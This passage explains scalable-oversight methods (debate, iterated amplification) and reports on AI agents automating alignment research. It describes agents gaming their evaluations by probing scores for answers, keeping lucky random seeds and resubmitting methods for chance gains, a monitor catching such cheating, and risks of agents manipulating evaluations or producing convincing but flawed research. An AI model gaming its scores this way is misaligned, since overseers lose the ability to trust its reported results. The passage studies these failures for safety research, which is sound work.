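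In these experiments, the debaters could quote the passage, which gave the judge an outside check on their claims. Kenton and colleagues (2024) also tested model judges on questions where the debaters had no extra text, and debate did not consistently improve on letting the judge answer alone. Debate seems to be better at giving the judge missing information than at making up for the judge's weaker reasoning.

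When nobody knows the answer, a developer can measure only the judge's verdict, so training rewards a persuasive false argument as much as a sound one. Two copies of the same model may also share a false belief, and then neither will challenge it, just as a self-trained model never rejects the errors it doesn't notice.

### Iterated amplification

In iterated amplification, which Christiano and colleagues described in 2018, the supervisor gets help from copies of the model. A person divides a hard question into parts, has the copies answer them, and combines the results. To review a large program, for example, each copy might check one function while the person considers how the functions fit together. The developer then trains a new model to give the combined answer directly. Copies of the new model help the person with harder questions, and the cycle repeats. AlphaZero learned in a similar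 way, by training its network to reproduce quickly what a slow search had found.

The method assumes that people can divide a hard judgement without losing what makes it hard. Checking arithmetic divides well, but whether a long essay is convincing may depend on how its parts work together. Errors can also multiply. If an answer combines eight parts, each 99% reliable, and one mistake spoils the whole, it will be right 92% of the time. If the next level combines eight answers like that one, it will be right only 53% of the time:

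0.99^8 ≈ 0.92 and 0.99^64 ≈ 0.53

The person therefore has to include checks that catch mistakes faster than they build up. The 2018 experiments did not test whether people can do this, because a program took the person's place in dividing the problems. The problems were also small algorithmic ones, such as finding the shortest path through a network.

Without an answer key, a person can break a question into subquestions in two different ways and compare the final answers. If the answers differ, at least one is wrong, but matching answers may still both depend on a false belief shared by the copies of the model.

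### AI agents as alignment researchers

In April 2026, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* described using AI agents, models that plan and carry out long tasks, to research weak-to-strong supervision. In the detailed account, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 proposed methods, ran experiments and shared their findings. Their task was to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to predict preferences, using labels from a 0.5-billion-parameter one.

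Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and the best recovered 23% of the gap. The agents recovered 97% in five days, or 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. One of their methods estimated how often the weak supervisor was wrong on each kind of question, then corrected its labels using the stronger model's judgement. Another used a version of epiplexity, measuring how much the loss on each example fell during training and giving less weight to labels from which the student seemed to learn nothing.

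The final student trained on weak labels, but the agents chose its training method using feedback based on correct ones. They could submit predictions as often as they liked and receive the share recovered, which is calculated from the true answers, so every score was an outside signal. The agents used several tricks that the researchers had not predicted. Some extracted answers by changing one prediction and seeing whether the score rose. Others tried many random starting points and kept the one that happened to score highest. On programming questions, agents ran the code to find out whether it worked, without using either the supervisor or the student.

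Tests on new tasks give a better idea of what the agents achieved. The programming test was also easy-to-hard, with easy and medium problems for training and harder ones for evaluation. The agents' best method transferred to both mathematics and programming, while another worked on mathematics but failed on programming, where the student's first guesses were poor. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production system, the score rose by half a point, which is indistinguishable from noise.

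*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) used another agent to make trained models less prone to flattery, political bias and a type of jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around safety training. In August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) extended the approach to ten faults, including deception and reward hacking. For each fault, five Claude Opus 4.8 agents proposed ways to train a small open model and received scores for them on three to five benchmarks. The agents could not use training data from stronger models, and 74% of their methods used the small model's own output.

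The best methods reduced each fault on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also helped in nearly all of a separate set of simulated conversations that Claude Sonnet 4.6 both ran and judged. Much of the training data came from the model being trained, but benchmarks determined which methods were kept, so the process was not a closed loop. Improvements from optimising a single benchmark did not carry over to others.

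Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, covering seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score and the human researchers closed 20%. But the researchers had up to eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing a result, while the agents' figure was the best of about 150 attempts. If 150 equally good methods had scores that varied by about 3 points through chance, the luckiest would score about 8 points above average. For these reasons, Chen and colleagues do not treat the result as a direct comparison.

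The methods that produced these improvements also made the models worse at following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The methods passed the agents' own check for lost ability because it could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Another version of the work, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), has a narrower title and says the methods "largely" preserve general capability.

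One experiment came closer to a weaker model supervising a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a model that scores slightly higher on a general index of capability. After about 60 hours and roughly 2,400 training examples, the early version scored 65% on the simulated conversations, against 72% for the released Opus 4.8. But it had already received some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 had optimised for the same kind of test that produced the final score. The capability gap was also far smaller than the gaps Burns and colleagues studied.

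### Research that nobody can mark

All these agents had a score to improve. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) considers alignment research that has no such score. It argues that even without sabotaging their work, agents could produce research that looks convincing but contains systematic errors. Deciding whether a future model will be safe requires many vague judgements that are hard to check. If people and agents miss the same mistakes, a team could become confident in a model that it has failed to align.

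Chen and colleagues chose faults with public benchmarks partly to avoid this problem. Their monitor caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of the 39 resubmitted the same method to get a higher score by chance. They warn that an agent optimising harder for a high score might manipulate the evaluation itself. A new or very rare fault has no benchmark, so the agents would have no score to improve. As a partial remedy, they suggest training a model to forecast the faults of the next generation from those of earlier ones. Developers could check its forecasts for past generations, but would have to act on the latest forecast before knowing whether it was right.
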